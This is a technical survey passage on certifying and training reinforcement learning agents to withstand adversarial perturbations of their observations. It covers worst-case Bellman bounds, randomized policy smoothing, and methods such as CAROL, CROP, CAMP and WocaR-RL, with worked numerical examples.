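Oikarinen and colleagues propose using the bounds to list the actions that an attack might cause at each state, then searching every sequence of listed actions. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, the lowest total reward, called the Absolute Worst-Case Reward, is a lower bound on the true worst case. The number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, so the researchers tested this only on the first 80 frames of Freeway.

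The faster measure, Greedy Worst-Case Reward, follows a single sequence of actions. At each state, it takes the listed action that the agent values least. It can miss the worst sequence for the same reason one-step attacks can. In the earlier fork example, stopping gives 5, while advancing leads to a choice between 10 and −10. Suppose the agent always advances and then chooses 10, and the bounds rule out no actions. The greedy measure stops at the fork, because the agent values stopping less than advancing, and returns 5, whereas the full search finds −10.

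The greedy measure can also be too low, because the list may include actions that no attack can cause, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. For Zhang and colleagues' RoadRunner agent, it gave 0, while the gradient attack left the agent with a reward of 44,300.

### From action probabilities to value

Certifying a stochastic policy's reward requires bounds on the action probabilities in every state the agent might reach, as well as the environment's transition probabilities and rewards (or bounds on them). It also requires the worst-case Bellman equation to combine these over time.

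Suppose the agent in the button example chooses its action with a softmax. With two actions, the probability of pressing left depends only on how much higher its score is:

probability of left = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference))

Without an attack, the difference is 2.2, so the probability is 0.9, as in the base policy. (With more actions, an action's lowest probability comes from combining its lowest score with the highest scores of all the others.) In B, let the true readings be 1.5 and 1, which give the same range of differences.

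Interval propagation guarantees a difference of at least 2.62 − 1.7 = 0.92, so the agent presses left with a probability of at least 0.715. A direct calculation of 4.4h₂ gives at least 1.32, and hence 0.789. Using the lowest probabilities of work and recover in the Bellman equations gives these certificates:

| What is known | Work, at least | Recover, at least | Certified value from A |
|---|---|---|---|
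| Exact range of the network's response | 0.789 | 0.789 | 6.39 |
| Interval bounds | 0.715 | 0.715 | 5.32 |
| Exact range, but recovery may fail up to 5% of the time | 0.789 | 0.750 | 6.34 |
| Exact range in A, nothing known about B | 0.789 | 0 | 2.72 |

An attacker who reports readings of 0.9 and 0.6 in A, and 1.4 and 1.1 in B, reduces the value to 6.39. The upper and lower bounds are then equal, so 6.39 is the worst-case value. The interval bounds also give a valid certificate, but it is lower because they include some policies that no attack can produce.

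The third row covers an imperfectly known environment by letting the adversary choose the failure rate as well. The last row has no bound in B, and the certificate falls by more than half even though the unattacked agent spends only about a tenth of its time there.

### Why a learned worst-case value is not a certificate

For large problems, one can train a neural network to estimate the solution of the worst-case Bellman equation. Even if the average error on test data is small, the estimate can be too high, especially in states that were rare in training, and an attack may lead the agent to those states.

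We can turn an estimate into a certificate by checking it. Let T again stand for one application of that equation, and suppose that an estimate Ŵ satisfies

Ŵ(s) ≤ (TŴ)(s)

in every state. Raising the values that go into T never lowers the values that come out, so applying T again and again gives a sequence that never falls. It converges to the true worst-case value, which must therefore be at least Ŵ.

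In the button example, an estimate of 6 for A and 5.2 for B passes and is a valid lower bound, because applying T once with the exact range of probabilities gives 6.04 and 5.25. An estimate of 7 for A and 6 for B fails, because T gives only 6.90 for A.

We can find the estimate by any method, but the inequality must hold in every state. With images or continuous sensor readings, checking the inequality requires proven bounds over whole regions of states and a reliable model of what happens next.

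### Following the whole system through time

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduces CAROL, a method that bounds the environment's outputs as well as the policy network's. CAROL learns a model of the environment during training. At each step, it calculates the range of observations the attacker could show the agent, then the range of actions the policy could take, and then the ranges of the reward and the next state.

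In the worked example, the state starts at 1, the agent's action equals its observation, and the attacker can shift the observation by 0.5. The reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is that sum plus random noise that averages to zero.

| Step | State | Observation and action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

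The total reward over the two steps is therefore between 4 and 8, compared with 6 without an attack. The lower bound is exact because an attacker who always lowers the observation by 0.5 achieves it.

Interval bounds are often much looser. Suppose the next state is again the state plus the action, but the agent's action is the negative of the state. Without any attack, the next state is always 0. If the state starts between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts the action in the same range. It then puts the next state between −2 and 2, because it doesn't account for the action's dependence on the state. The range doubles at each step and reaches ±1,024 after ten steps.

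In more complex problems, CAROL samples the starting state and the random noise, calculates a lower bound for each sample and averages the results. Each bound allows for a measured error in the learned model. Yang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's expected reward under the worst attack is at least

average bound − √(variance of the bounds / (δN)) − [1 − (1 − δ_E)^T] C

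Here N is the number of samples, T is the number of steps, C is a constant, and δ_E is the probability that the model's error exceeds the allowance at a given step. The experiments used 25 starting states and δ_E = 0.1. For 95% confidence, the middle term is 0.89 standard deviations, and over ten steps the last term is 0.65C. The certified rewards plotted in the paper are the average bounds with neither term subtracted, so the theorem guarantees less than the plotted values.

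Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four MuJoCo robots. They trained with perturbation budgets of 0.05 or 0.075 but certified only for 1/255, about 0.004, because the bounds loosen at every step. Even with this smaller budget, CAROL no longer gave good certificates at a horizon of 10 steps for Ant and 20 for HalfCheetah, while full episodes can last 1,000 steps. Its certificates were still better than those for two agents whose robust training handled each step separately, including a version of RADIAL.

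*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also passes sets of states through the agent's networks during training. It uses zonotopes, which are polytopes that, unlike simple intervals, can represent relationships between variables.

### How far verification reaches in 2026

Marzari and colleagues describe tools for checking single decisions as the most mature part of the field. They find no standard benchmarks for checking behaviour over many steps, and identify scale as the main obstacle there. Their running-time comparison covers single decisions by fully connected networks on small tasks such as CartPole and LunarLander.

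Longer calculations are possible if the method tracks how variables depend on each other. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) represents the possible states at each step as a simple formula in the starting state plus a range for the remaining error. The paper's tool combines this representation with CROWN bounds for neural networks and runs on a graphics processor.

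| Test by Shen and Chou | Size | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural model of an environment | three hidden layers of 96 units | 10 | about as tight as CROWN and 100 times faster |
| Ten-joint robot arm | 40 state variables | 100 | range of the hand's horizontal position 1.5 times the sampled range, after splitting the starting set into 512 parts |
| Six linked quadrotors | 72 state variables | 100 | position ranges 1.37 times the sampled ranges on average |

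The neural model in the first row had random weights. The quadrotor calculation took about 0.2 seconds for two seconds of flight. Longer horizons remain difficult. In tests of a neural quadrotor controller on trajectories up to five times longer than usual, 42% of the calculations gave infinitely large sets. Splitting the starting set reduced this to 24%.

These bounds cover uncertainty about the starting state. To cover an observation attack, the calculation would also have to widen the controller's input at every step, which would make the sets grow faster.

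The sets contain states, not rewards, but if we know the reward function, we can calculate a lower bound on the total discounted reward. We add up the lowest discounted reward in each step's set and assume the lowest possible reward after the last step. With γ = 0.99, the first 10 steps carry only 10% of the total discounted weight and the first 100 carry 63%. A calculation that covers only a few steps therefore assumes the lowest possible reward for most of the weight, even if its sets are exact.

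When the environment is modeled by a learned network, the guarantee applies to that network and extends to the real system only if there is a reliable limit on the difference between the two. Adding random noise to the agent's observations is one way to avoid needing a model, as Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) do in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*.

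### Certificates learned from samples

If the states are few enough to list, an agent can learn the environment and the certificate together. Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates (ARRLC), Liu and colleagues' algorithm for an adversary who takes control with probability ρ, does this for episodes with a fixed number of steps, H. After each episode it updates its estimates of the rewards and transition probabilities. It adds a margin for sampling error to each action value to get the optimistic estimate mentioned earlier, and subtracts a margin to get the pessimistic one. The margins shrink as the agent tries each action more often.

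Take a single decision with ρ = 0.1, where work has an estimated value of 0.8 and slip 0.2, each with a margin of 0.05. The agent prefers work and the adversary prefers slip, so the bounds are

lower: 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.69

upper: 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.79

In longer episodes, ARRLC works backwards from the last step and applies the same calculation in every state. With high probability, the resulting interval contains both the worst-case value of the current policy and the highest worst-case value that any policy could achieve. At the end, the algorithm returns the policy with the narrowest interval.

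Liu and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the total amount by which the policies used in training fall short of the best worst-case value. For S states, A actions and K episodes, with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of the order of

√(SAH³K) + S²AH³

apart from logarithmic factors. The same expression bounds the sum of the intervals' widths. Once K is large, four times as many episodes therefore halve the average width.

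The second term can matter for many episodes. One test problem is a 4-by-12 grid with a cliff along one edge, four actions and H = 100. Here S²AH³ is about 9 billion, so guaranteeing an error of at most 1, when the largest possible total is 100, takes billions of episodes even before constants and logarithms are included. The first term dominates only for errors below 1/S (the paper prints H/S). In practice the intervals may narrow much sooner, and the algorithm outputs them after every episode. The published results include the rewards under disturbed actions but not the widths of the intervals.

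ARRLC certifies only the policies it learns, and only against an adversary who takes control with probability ρ. These policies are deterministic, so an observation attack that can change the action in some state can change it on every visit to that state. The model covers such an attack only if ρ = 1, which gives the adversary complete control.

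## What can be certified by adding random noise to observations?

Bounds propagated through a network and an environment loosen with every layer and time step. Randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification, avoids propagating bounds through either. The agent adds random noise to each observation before choosing an action, which limits how much an attacker can change the outcome. This limit holds for any network and environment, so a developer can certify the agent's reward just by running the noisy agent many times.

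### How noise limits an attacker

Suppose an agent reads one sensor, whose true reading is 0, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. It then acts on a number drawn from a bell curve centred at 0. An attacker who raises the reading by ε moves the centre to ε. If ε is small compared with σ, the two curves overlap heavily. The total variation distance between them is

2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For ε = 0.5σ the distance is 0.197, so the attack can't change the probability of any outcome by more than that, whatever the agent does with the number.

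We can do better if we know the probability p that an outcome, such as the right action, has without an attack. The attack does the most damage if the outcome happens for exactly those noisy readings that the shift makes relatively rarest, which are all the readings below some threshold. (This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics.) For p = 0.9, the threshold is 1.28σ. After a shift of 0.5σ it lies only 0.78σ above the centre, and the probability falls to 0.78. In general, the probability under attack is at least

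Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The formula also holds for images, with ε as the Euclidean distance between the true and false image, because only the noise along the direction of the shift matters.

### Why the proof for image classifiers is not enough

Unlike a classifier, which makes one decision, an agent makes many, and an attacker can watch what happens between them. Suppose the agent turns left if its first noisy reading is negative and right otherwise. The attacker can learn something about the noise from the turn, then raise the second reading after a left turn and lower it after a right turn.

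The second shift now depends on the first noise value, so the two noisy readings are correlated. Their joint distribution is no longer a bell curve moved to a new centre, and the threshold argument doesn't apply directly.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the bound still holds. They give the attacker a total budget B for the episode, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared Euclidean norms of the perturbations at all steps. The attacker can divide this budget in any way across the steps and choose each perturbation after seeing everything so far.

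The proof first replaces a randomized attacker with a deterministic one, since at least one of the deterministic plans the attacker might draw does as much damage as the average. It also allows the attacker to use any leftover budget at the last step, which can only weaken the bound. It then merges the attacks, starting from the last step.

If the last two perturbations have sizes a and b, the attack changes the likelihood of a given pair of noise values by a factor that depends on a weighted sum of the noise in the two attacked directions. This sum is Gaussian with standard deviation σ√(a² + b²), however the attacker divides the budget between the steps. A single perturbation of size √(a² + b²) at the earlier step therefore gives the same worst-case bound. Repeating this replacement moves the whole budget into one perturbation at the first step, where the threshold argument works.

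The result applies to any yes-or-no event in the episode, such as winning or scoring above some total. If the event has probability p for the noisy agent without an attack, then

probability under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

By the theorem, an agent that wins 90% of its games still wins at least 78% of them against any attacker with B = 0.5σ. This bound holds even if the attacker changes some of the agent's actions, whereas a certificate that requires every action to stay the same would fail. The theorem also covers continuous actions, partially observed states and agents with memory.

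Kumar and colleagues show that no better formula exists if we know only p, B and σ. Their example is a one-step game in which the agent wins exactly when its noisy reading is below a threshold. Most games are not like this, so the worst-case value of a particular agent may be much higher than its certificate.

### From winning to expected reward

To bound the expected total reward, we can apply the formula to the probability of reaching each score above zero and add the results. Suppose an agent can score 0, 1 or 2 points, with a 95% chance of at least one point and an 80% chance of two. Its expected score is 0.95 + 0.80 = 1.75. With B = 0.5σ, the formula lowers these probabilities to 0.874 and 0.634, so the expected score under attack is at least about 1.51.

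A developer has to estimate the probabilities from a finite number of episodes. Kumar and colleagues use 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, which gives every estimated probability a margin of error of 0.0136 under one of their two methods. With that margin, an observed win rate of 90% guarantees only p ≥ 0.886, and the certificate for B = 0.5σ falls from 0.78 to 0.76.

The sample size also limits how large an attack we can certify. If an agent wins all 10,000 games, an exact binomial test at 95% confidence gives p ≥ 0.9997. The certified win rate then drops to one half when B reaches 3.4σ. Winning a million games out of a million would raise this limit only to about 4.5σ. To certify much larger attacks, the agent must add more noise and still perform well.

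### What policy smoothing certified in tests

Kumar and colleagues tested their method on Cartpole, Mountain Car, a single round of Pong and 250 steps of Freeway. The attacker could change each Atari frame only once, when it first appeared, and the agent kept the altered frame in memory. The Atari games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. Without this randomness, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen, which would make it immune to any observation attack.

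In Cartpole and one-round Pong, the noisy agents' certified reward was higher than the reward an ordinary agent earned under an actual attack with the same budget. The certified reward is a lower bound that holds against any attack within that budget.

When Kumar and colleagues attacked the noisy agents too, the agents did much better than their certificates guaranteed. They could not tell whether the certificates were too pessimistic or the attack was too weak. Attacking a noisy agent is difficult because a false observation can make an action best on average over the noise, but the agent may still choose a different action given the particular noise it draws.

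The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has 21 points. The bound accounts for environments where one early perturbation ruins everything that follows, but each round of Pong starts almost afresh.

The whole-episode certificate can be loose, as in a match of 21 independent rounds, each of which the noisy agent wins with probability 0.9. If the attacker has a budget of B = σ and divides it between the rounds in advance, the average win probability stays above 0.85. The certificate guarantees only 0.61 for each round, because it allows for the entire budget to affect every round.

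### Budgets for each step

Most of the attacks in earlier sections had a fresh budget at every step. If each perturbation has Euclidean size at most ε, their combined Euclidean size over H steps is at most ε√H, so we can apply the episode bound with B = ε√H. The guarantee weakens as the episode gets longer. The table shows this for an agent that wins 90% of its games, with a small budget of ε = 0.05σ per step.

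| Steps in the episode | B/σ | Certified win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Per-pixel budgets are even harder to certify. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 frame by 1/255 moves the frame a Euclidean distance of 0.33. Over the roughly 100 steps of a Pong round, this comes to B = 3.3, so keeping B/σ at 0.5 would require noise with σ = 6.6, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1. The PA-AD attack reduced a Pong agent to the minimum score with a budget of 0.0002 per pixel, and even that budget would require σ = 0.34.

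If we know the environment, we can avoid the √H by smoothing one state at a time. Suppose the agent in the work-and-slip example works and recovers each with probability 0.9 after noise is added, and the attacker can shift each observation by ε = 0.25σ. In each state, the formula for a single decision guarantees that the probability of that action under attack is at least Φ(1.28 − 0.25) = 0.849. The Bellman equations then give a lower bound on the value under attack.

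Without the transition probabilities, we can still bound the expected reward at each step. An attacker has made t + 1 perturbations by the time the agent receives the reward at step t (counting from 0), so we use B = 0.25σ√(t + 1) for that reward.

| Method | Value from A | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8.19 | |
| Bound in each state, then the Bellman equations | at least 7.33 | the policy's noisy action probabilities and the environment |
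| Episode bound for each step's reward | at least 5.75 | average rewards from noisy episodes |

The first certificate is much better because it uses the fact that mistakes in this environment do only temporary damage, but it is not feasible for agents that play from images.

### Three certificates from CROP

*CROP* uses smoothing with a per-step budget in three ways. Two of them certify an agent that makes many noisy copies of each observation, averages its network's action values over them, and takes the action with the highest average. The agent of Kumar and colleagues instead acts on one noisy copy of each observation.

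The first certificate covers a single action. Rescale the averages so that the network's lowest possible output is 0 and its highest is 1, and let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest. The best action can't change if the perturbation is smaller than

r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

For q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.4, this radius is 0.39σ. With 10,000 noisy copies and the confidence level used in the paper, the sampling margin on each average is 0.012, which reduces the radius to 0.36σ. If the two averages differ by less than 0.024, the method can't certify the action. This is an obstacle for agents like DQN, whose action values are often close together.

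More noise increases σ in the formula but also tends to bring q₁ and q₂ closer together. In Freeway, the RADIAL agent had its largest radius, about 1.6, at σ = 1. Agents trained by the method of Zhang and colleagues reached a radius of more than 2 at σ = 4, while an ordinary DQN agent gained nothing from raising σ above about 0.1. In Pong, most agents did best with σ between 0.01 and 0.03.

In Pong, the radius is large when the ball approaches the agent's paddle, because one action is then clearly better than the rest, and small when the ball is flying away or has left the screen. Many of the actions an attacker can easily change therefore hardly matter.

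### Bounds on a whole episode's reward

For the second certificate, *CROP* adds noise once per step, as Kumar and colleagues do, and bounds either the expected reward or a percentile of it. The bound on the expected reward subtracts

√(2/π) × (ε√H/σ) × (highest possible reward − lowest)

from the average reward in noisy episodes. If an agent wins 90% of its games and ε√H = 0.5σ, this guarantees a win rate of only 0.50, compared with 0.78 from Kumar and colleagues' formula. *CROP* itself calls this bound too loose for practical use.

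The percentile bound is much better. It bounds the median reward under attack by a lower percentile of the rewards without an attack, namely Φ(−ε√H/σ). When ε√H = 0.5σ, this is the 31st percentile. For larger attacks the percentile approaches zero, and eventually even the worst sampled episode isn't low enough to serve as a bound. With 10,000 episodes of 500 steps, this happens when ε exceeds about 0.15σ.

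Both bounds also hold against an attacker who adapts during the episode, although *CROP* states that they don't cover this case because its proofs assume a perturbation sequence fixed in advance. The percentile bound is Kumar and colleagues' formula with B = ε√H, so their theorem extends it to adaptive attackers. The theorem also extends the expected-reward bound, and shows that this bound would still hold if it subtracted half as much.

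### Searching a tree of possible episodes

The third certificate uses the same kind of exhaustive search as Oikarinen and colleagues' Absolute Worst-Case Reward, but gets the list of possible actions from smoothing. At each state, the search computes the smallest perturbation that might make the policy choose the second-best action, the third-best and so on. After finding the lowest total reward for one perturbation budget, it raises the budget to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and extends the search tree.

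The search needs an environment that is deterministic and can return to earlier states, and the result applies to one starting state. *CROP* reports these certified scores for Freeway, where the agent scores a point each time it crosses a road:

| Perturbation per step | Agent's training method | Noise σ | Certified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Zhang and colleagues | 0.005 | 3 |
| 1.2 | RADIAL | 0.75 | 2 |
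| 1.2 | RADIAL | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | RADIAL | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | RADIAL | 4.0 | 0 |

These episodes lasted 200 steps. In Pong, the search gave non-zero certificates only for small perturbations and little noise. In CartPole and a highway-driving simulation, where the agent earns a reward at almost every step, the researchers searched only ten steps ahead.

For some agents in Freeway, a gradient attack lowered the reward exactly to the certified value over a wide range of attack budgets. At those budgets, the certified value is therefore the worst-case reward from that starting state, subject to the confidence level of the sampling.

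If each state's calculation is right with probability 0.95 and the search visits N states the attacker could exploit, *CROP* gives the probability that all N are right as 0.95^N, which is below one half for N = 14. To get 95% confidence for 1,000 such states together, we can require an error rate of 0.00005 for each, which raises the sampling margin only from 0.012 to 0.022.

The running time is harder to reduce, since it can grow exponentially. Searches took between a few hours and five days. The agent is also slow, because each decision used 10,000 passes through the network, which took two to nine seconds.

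### Certificates for a cautious decision-maker

The certificates so far mostly concern expected reward, which treats a steady 5 points and an even chance of 0 or 10 as equally good. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, developed a more general way to bound the expected reward of a smoothed agent, which also handles other distance measures and attacks on actions. Li and colleagues extend it to a measure that penalises risk. For a total reward R, the measure is

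(1/β) ln E[e^(βR)]

where E is the average over episodes and β is negative. As β approaches 0, the measure becomes the ordinary expected reward, and a more negative β gives more weight to bad episodes. If an agent earns 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, its expected reward is 9, but with β = −0.2 the measure is only 7.53.

To find a lower bound, Li and colleagues consider every distribution of episodes within some distance ε′ of the ordinary noisy one. This set is larger than what the attacker can produce, but it is convex, so the minimisation is tractable. Their Theorem 1 reduces it from a search over distributions to a search over two numbers, ξ > 0 and η:

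max over ξ and η of ξ ( η − E[ φ*(η + ε′ + e^(βR)/ξ) ] )

The function φ* depends on the distance used to measure the change in the distribution. The average is over episodes without an attack, so a developer can estimate it by running the agent. The maximum is a lower bound on −E[e^(βR)], which converts directly into a lower bound on the risk measure. The reported certificates hold with 99% confidence.

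For total variation distance, ε′ = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, and the worst-case distribution moves probability ε′ from the best episodes to the worst, just as a policy adversary moves probability between actions. With ε = 0.5σ, the agent in the example still earns 10 with probability at least 0.703. In the worst case, its expected reward falls from 9 to 7.03, and the risk measure falls further, from 7.53 to 4.68.

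Li and colleagues derive ε′ under the assumption that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. This assumption is unnecessary for the two budgets they test, which limit either the sum of the absolute changes over the episode or their Euclidean size. The merging argument of Kumar and colleagues shows that spreading the attack over later steps can't shift the distribution of episodes more than perturbing the first observation alone can.

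### Does risk-averse training raise the certificates?

Li and colleagues trained agents with different values of β and certified each agent with several other values, including the risk-neutral one. The tasks were CartPole, Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft on a pad), and maintaining a machine that wears out. Risk-averse training generally gave higher certificates than risk-neutral training, even for the ordinary expected reward, and the advantage was largest for large perturbations.

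More caution in training improved the certificates up to a point, then weakened them. In Lunar Lander, certificates for expected reward rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. Certificates in the other tasks also rose and then fell.

The maintenance problem suggests a reason. The agent sees a wear level between 0 and 10 and should repair the machine once the level passes a threshold. A repair costs 2 before the machine reaches the last stage of wear and 5 afterwards. A cautious agent repairs earlier, so a false reading is less likely to make it miss a machine that needs repair. An extremely cautious agent wastes money repairing machines that are still in good condition.

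The noise levels may also explain part of the result. In Lunar Lander, σ was 0.05, while the perturbation budgets ranged up to 1. At a budget of 0.3, ε′ is already 0.997, so the certificate has to allow for almost any distribution of episodes and reflects little more than the lowest rewards in ordinary episodes. Risk-averse training is designed to raise these rewards, so the comparison at large budgets may reflect rare bad landings more than resistance to attack.

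### The price of the noise

Each certificate applies only to the agent with noise added to its observations, so removing the noise after the test removes the guarantee. But keeping the noise can make the agent much worse at its task. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), where several agents must find paths through a shared space, adding noise with σ = 0.10 lowered the success rate without an attack to about 65% for every training method. The researchers therefore used the agents without noise and treated the certificate only as a check on how smoothly the policy responds to its input.

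*Breaking the Barrier* (2024) found a similar problem in earlier smoothed agents, including those from *CROP* and Kumar and colleagues. When not attacked, these agents earned notably less reward than ordinary agents, and under attack they earned little or no more. The paper proposes new training methods, S-DQN for discrete actions and S-PPO for continuous ones, and reports that the resulting agents earn more reward than the earlier smoothed agents with or without an attack.

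The simplest way to prepare an agent for noise is to train it with noise, as Kumar and colleagues did. This teaches the agent to earn reward despite the noise, but it doesn't directly increase the size of the attack the certificate can cover.

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, train for that size, called the certified radius. The usual way to find it is to try different budgets until the certified reward drops to a chosen target, which gives a training algorithm no gradient to follow. They replace this search with an explicit formula. If r₁ is the lowest reward in a sample of episodes and p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of earning at least that much, the agent's expected reward stays above a target T for every attack with

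B ≤ σ [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(T/r₁)]

Suppose the lowest reward in 10,000 episodes is 100 and the target is 80. With the same sampling margin as before, p₁ is 0.986 and the formula certifies the target against attacks up to 1.37σ. The bound is conservative because it counts every better episode as earning only 100.

The formula still depends on whole episodes, so CAMP breaks it into a radius for each decision and adds that radius to the training objective. On its own, the extra term can distort the action values the agent is learning. A second network therefore learns the task in the ordinary way, and the agent learns to imitate that network's choices while enlarging its own radius.

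Wang and colleagues report certified expected rewards up to twice those of agents trained by other methods. Their method applies to deep Q-learning with discrete actions. The certificates come from the full calculation over all sampled rewards, so they remain valid even if the formula used in training is inaccurate.

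## Can training make the worst reachable value better?

CAMP trains an agent so that its certificate covers larger attacks. Other training methods try to change the reachable value set itself, either by raising its lowest value function or by making the whole set smaller. A method can do the second without the first. The work-and-slip example shows this if we keep the total variation budget at 0.1 in each state and vary the base policy:

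| Base probability of both work and recover | Value of A without an attack | Reachable values of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 8.19 | 6.56 to 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 8.19 to 10 |

The agent that never works has by far the smallest range and the lowest worst case. Against observation attacks, its range would shrink to the single value 0, because it slips whatever it sees and so changing its observations can't change its actions. The worst-case value is the ordinary value minus the largest loss an attack can cause, so reducing that loss raises the worst case unless the ordinary value falls by at least as much.

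*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* compares training methods by their effect on the set of reachable values. Penalising changes in the policy shrinks the set, but its worst value may still be low. Training against attacks raises the worst value, but it doesn't control the size of the set and may reduce reward when there is no attack. The paper's own method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR-RL), tries to shrink the set and raise its worst value.

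The earlier bound on the loss, δΔ/(1 − γ), also suggests two defences. An agent can respond less to false observations, which lowers δ, or avoid situations where a mistake loses a lot of value, which lowers Δ. In the fork from the section on practical attacks, stopping earns 5 and advancing leads to a choice between 10 and a trap worth −10. An agent that always advances and then avoids the trap earns 10. If an adversary can move 0.3 of probability in each state, this agent's worst-case value is 4, while an agent that always stops has a worst-case value of 4.7. If training cuts the probability the adversary can move to 0.1, advancing becomes the better choice again, with a worst-case value of 7.7.

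### Penalising changes in the policy

Zhang and colleagues derive their penalty from their bound on the loss. This bound grows with the distance between the agent's action distributions at the true observation and at a false one. The bound uses the worst state, which is hard to find, so they sum the penalty over the states the agent visits in training.

When PPO controls a robot, the policy is usually a normal distribution whose mean μ comes from a network. If the standard deviation σ is the same in every state, the penalty for one action dimension is the KL divergence

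max over permitted s̄ of [μ(s̄) − μ(s)]² / (2σ²)

Training must first find the false observation s̄ that maximises this expression, then adjust the network to reduce it. A gradient search that starts from the true observation stays there, because the expression is at its minimum, with zero gradient. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or use bounds on the network's outputs to calculate an upper limit on the penalty and minimise that limit. They call the method SA-PPO.

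Their version for DQN, SA-DQN, only tries to keep the best action the same. If a* is the action with the highest score at the true observation, the penalty in each state is

max { max over s̄ and a ≠ a* of [Q(s̄,a) − Q(s̄,a*)], −c }

Suppose c = 1 and the closest alternative action scores 0.4 below a* at the worst false observation. The penalty is then −0.4, and training can lower it by widening the gap between the two scores. Once the gap reaches 1, widening it further doesn't lower the penalty.

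Scores under attack depend on how training finds the worst observation. With changes limited to 1/255 per pixel, SA-DQN agents trained with a gradient search scored 20,402 in RoadRunner under a gradient attack, while those trained with output bounds scored 44,732. In Freeway the scores were 23.7 and 30.0. A valid upper bound covers all harmful observations, including those a search can miss during training.

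The penalty doesn't account for what happens after a changed action. It penalizes a harmless change and a disastrous one equally if they move the action distribution by the same amount.

### Training against a learned attacker

Another approach is to train the agent under attack, but early attempts went badly. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO agent during half of its training steps, its reward without an attack was only 174 in Hopper, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary agent, and −11 in Walker, compared with 4,620. One problem was that the attack searched for the observation to which the agent's value network gave the lowest value. An observation that looks like a bad situation doesn't necessarily make the agent act badly in the real one.

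In 2021, Zhang and colleagues introduced Alternating Training with Learned Adversaries (ATLA), which uses the SA-RL attack. The method freezes the agent while an attacker learns to minimise the agent's reward, then freezes the attacker while the agent learns from episodes under attack, and repeats both steps. Sun and colleagues replaced SA-RL with their PA-AD attack and called the result PA-ATLA.

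Both methods account for long-term consequences, because the attacker and the agent learn from whole episodes. But training a second learner takes many more interactions with the environment, and the agent may learn to resist only the attackers it trained against. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* reports that a Walker agent trained with PA-ATLA learned to hop on one leg, and suggests that this may be a sign of such overfitting. The WocaR-RL agent lowered its body instead.

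The published comparison of ATLA with SA-PPO doesn't isolate the effect of the learned attacker. Sun and colleagues used the most robust version of ATLA, which also includes the penalty on policy changes and a network with memory. Memory can help because one false observation doesn't erase what the agent saw before.

### Learning the worst-case value without an attacker

WocaR-RL replaces the attacker with a network that estimates the worst-case Bellman equation. At each training step, it uses bounds on the policy network's outputs to list the actions that an attacker could cause in the next state s′. With discrete actions, an action is on the list if its highest possible score exceeds the lowest possible score of every other action. A second network, the worst-attack critic, then learns to match

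r(s,a) + γ min over listed a′ of Q_worst(s′,a′)

where Q_worst is the critic's own estimate. The data can come from ordinary episodes, because the attack happens only inside this calculation.

The fork shows how the critic guides the policy. If the bounds prove that an attacker can't make the agent choose the trap, advancing has a worst-attack value of 10. If they can't rule this out, the value is −10 and stopping is better. The agent trains on a mixture of ordinary and worst-attack values, so it learns to prefer actions that remain good under later attacks.

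WocaR-RL also adds the penalty of Zhang and colleagues, weighted in each state by how much the choice of action matters:

w(s) = max_a Q(s,a) − min_a Q(s,a)

In Pong, this weight was high when the ball was close to the agent's paddle and low when no action made much difference. Removing the weight made agents less robust in the MuJoCo tests, and adding it to SA-PPO improved SA-PPO.

Like any learned worst-case value, the critic's estimate is not a certificate. With continuous actions, the gradient search for the minimum may miss it. The implementation notes for the robot experiments also mention using projected gradient descent to find the range of actions. This method can miss extreme actions that proven bounds would include. In the experiments, the critic's estimates followed the same trend as the reward under PA-AD but were on a different scale.

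WocaR-RL also needed less training than PA-ATLA, which trains against an attacker. In Hopper, WocaR-RL took 2 million steps and 2.3 hours, compared with 5 million steps and 5.2 hours for PA-ATLA. In Ant, it took 7.5 million steps instead of 10 million.

### Reweighting ordinary episodes

Adversarial Importance Sampling (Advis), which Andam and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates the reward under attack by giving more weight to ordinary episodes in which the agent happened to make the mistakes an attacker would cause. It uses neither an attacker nor an extra critic.

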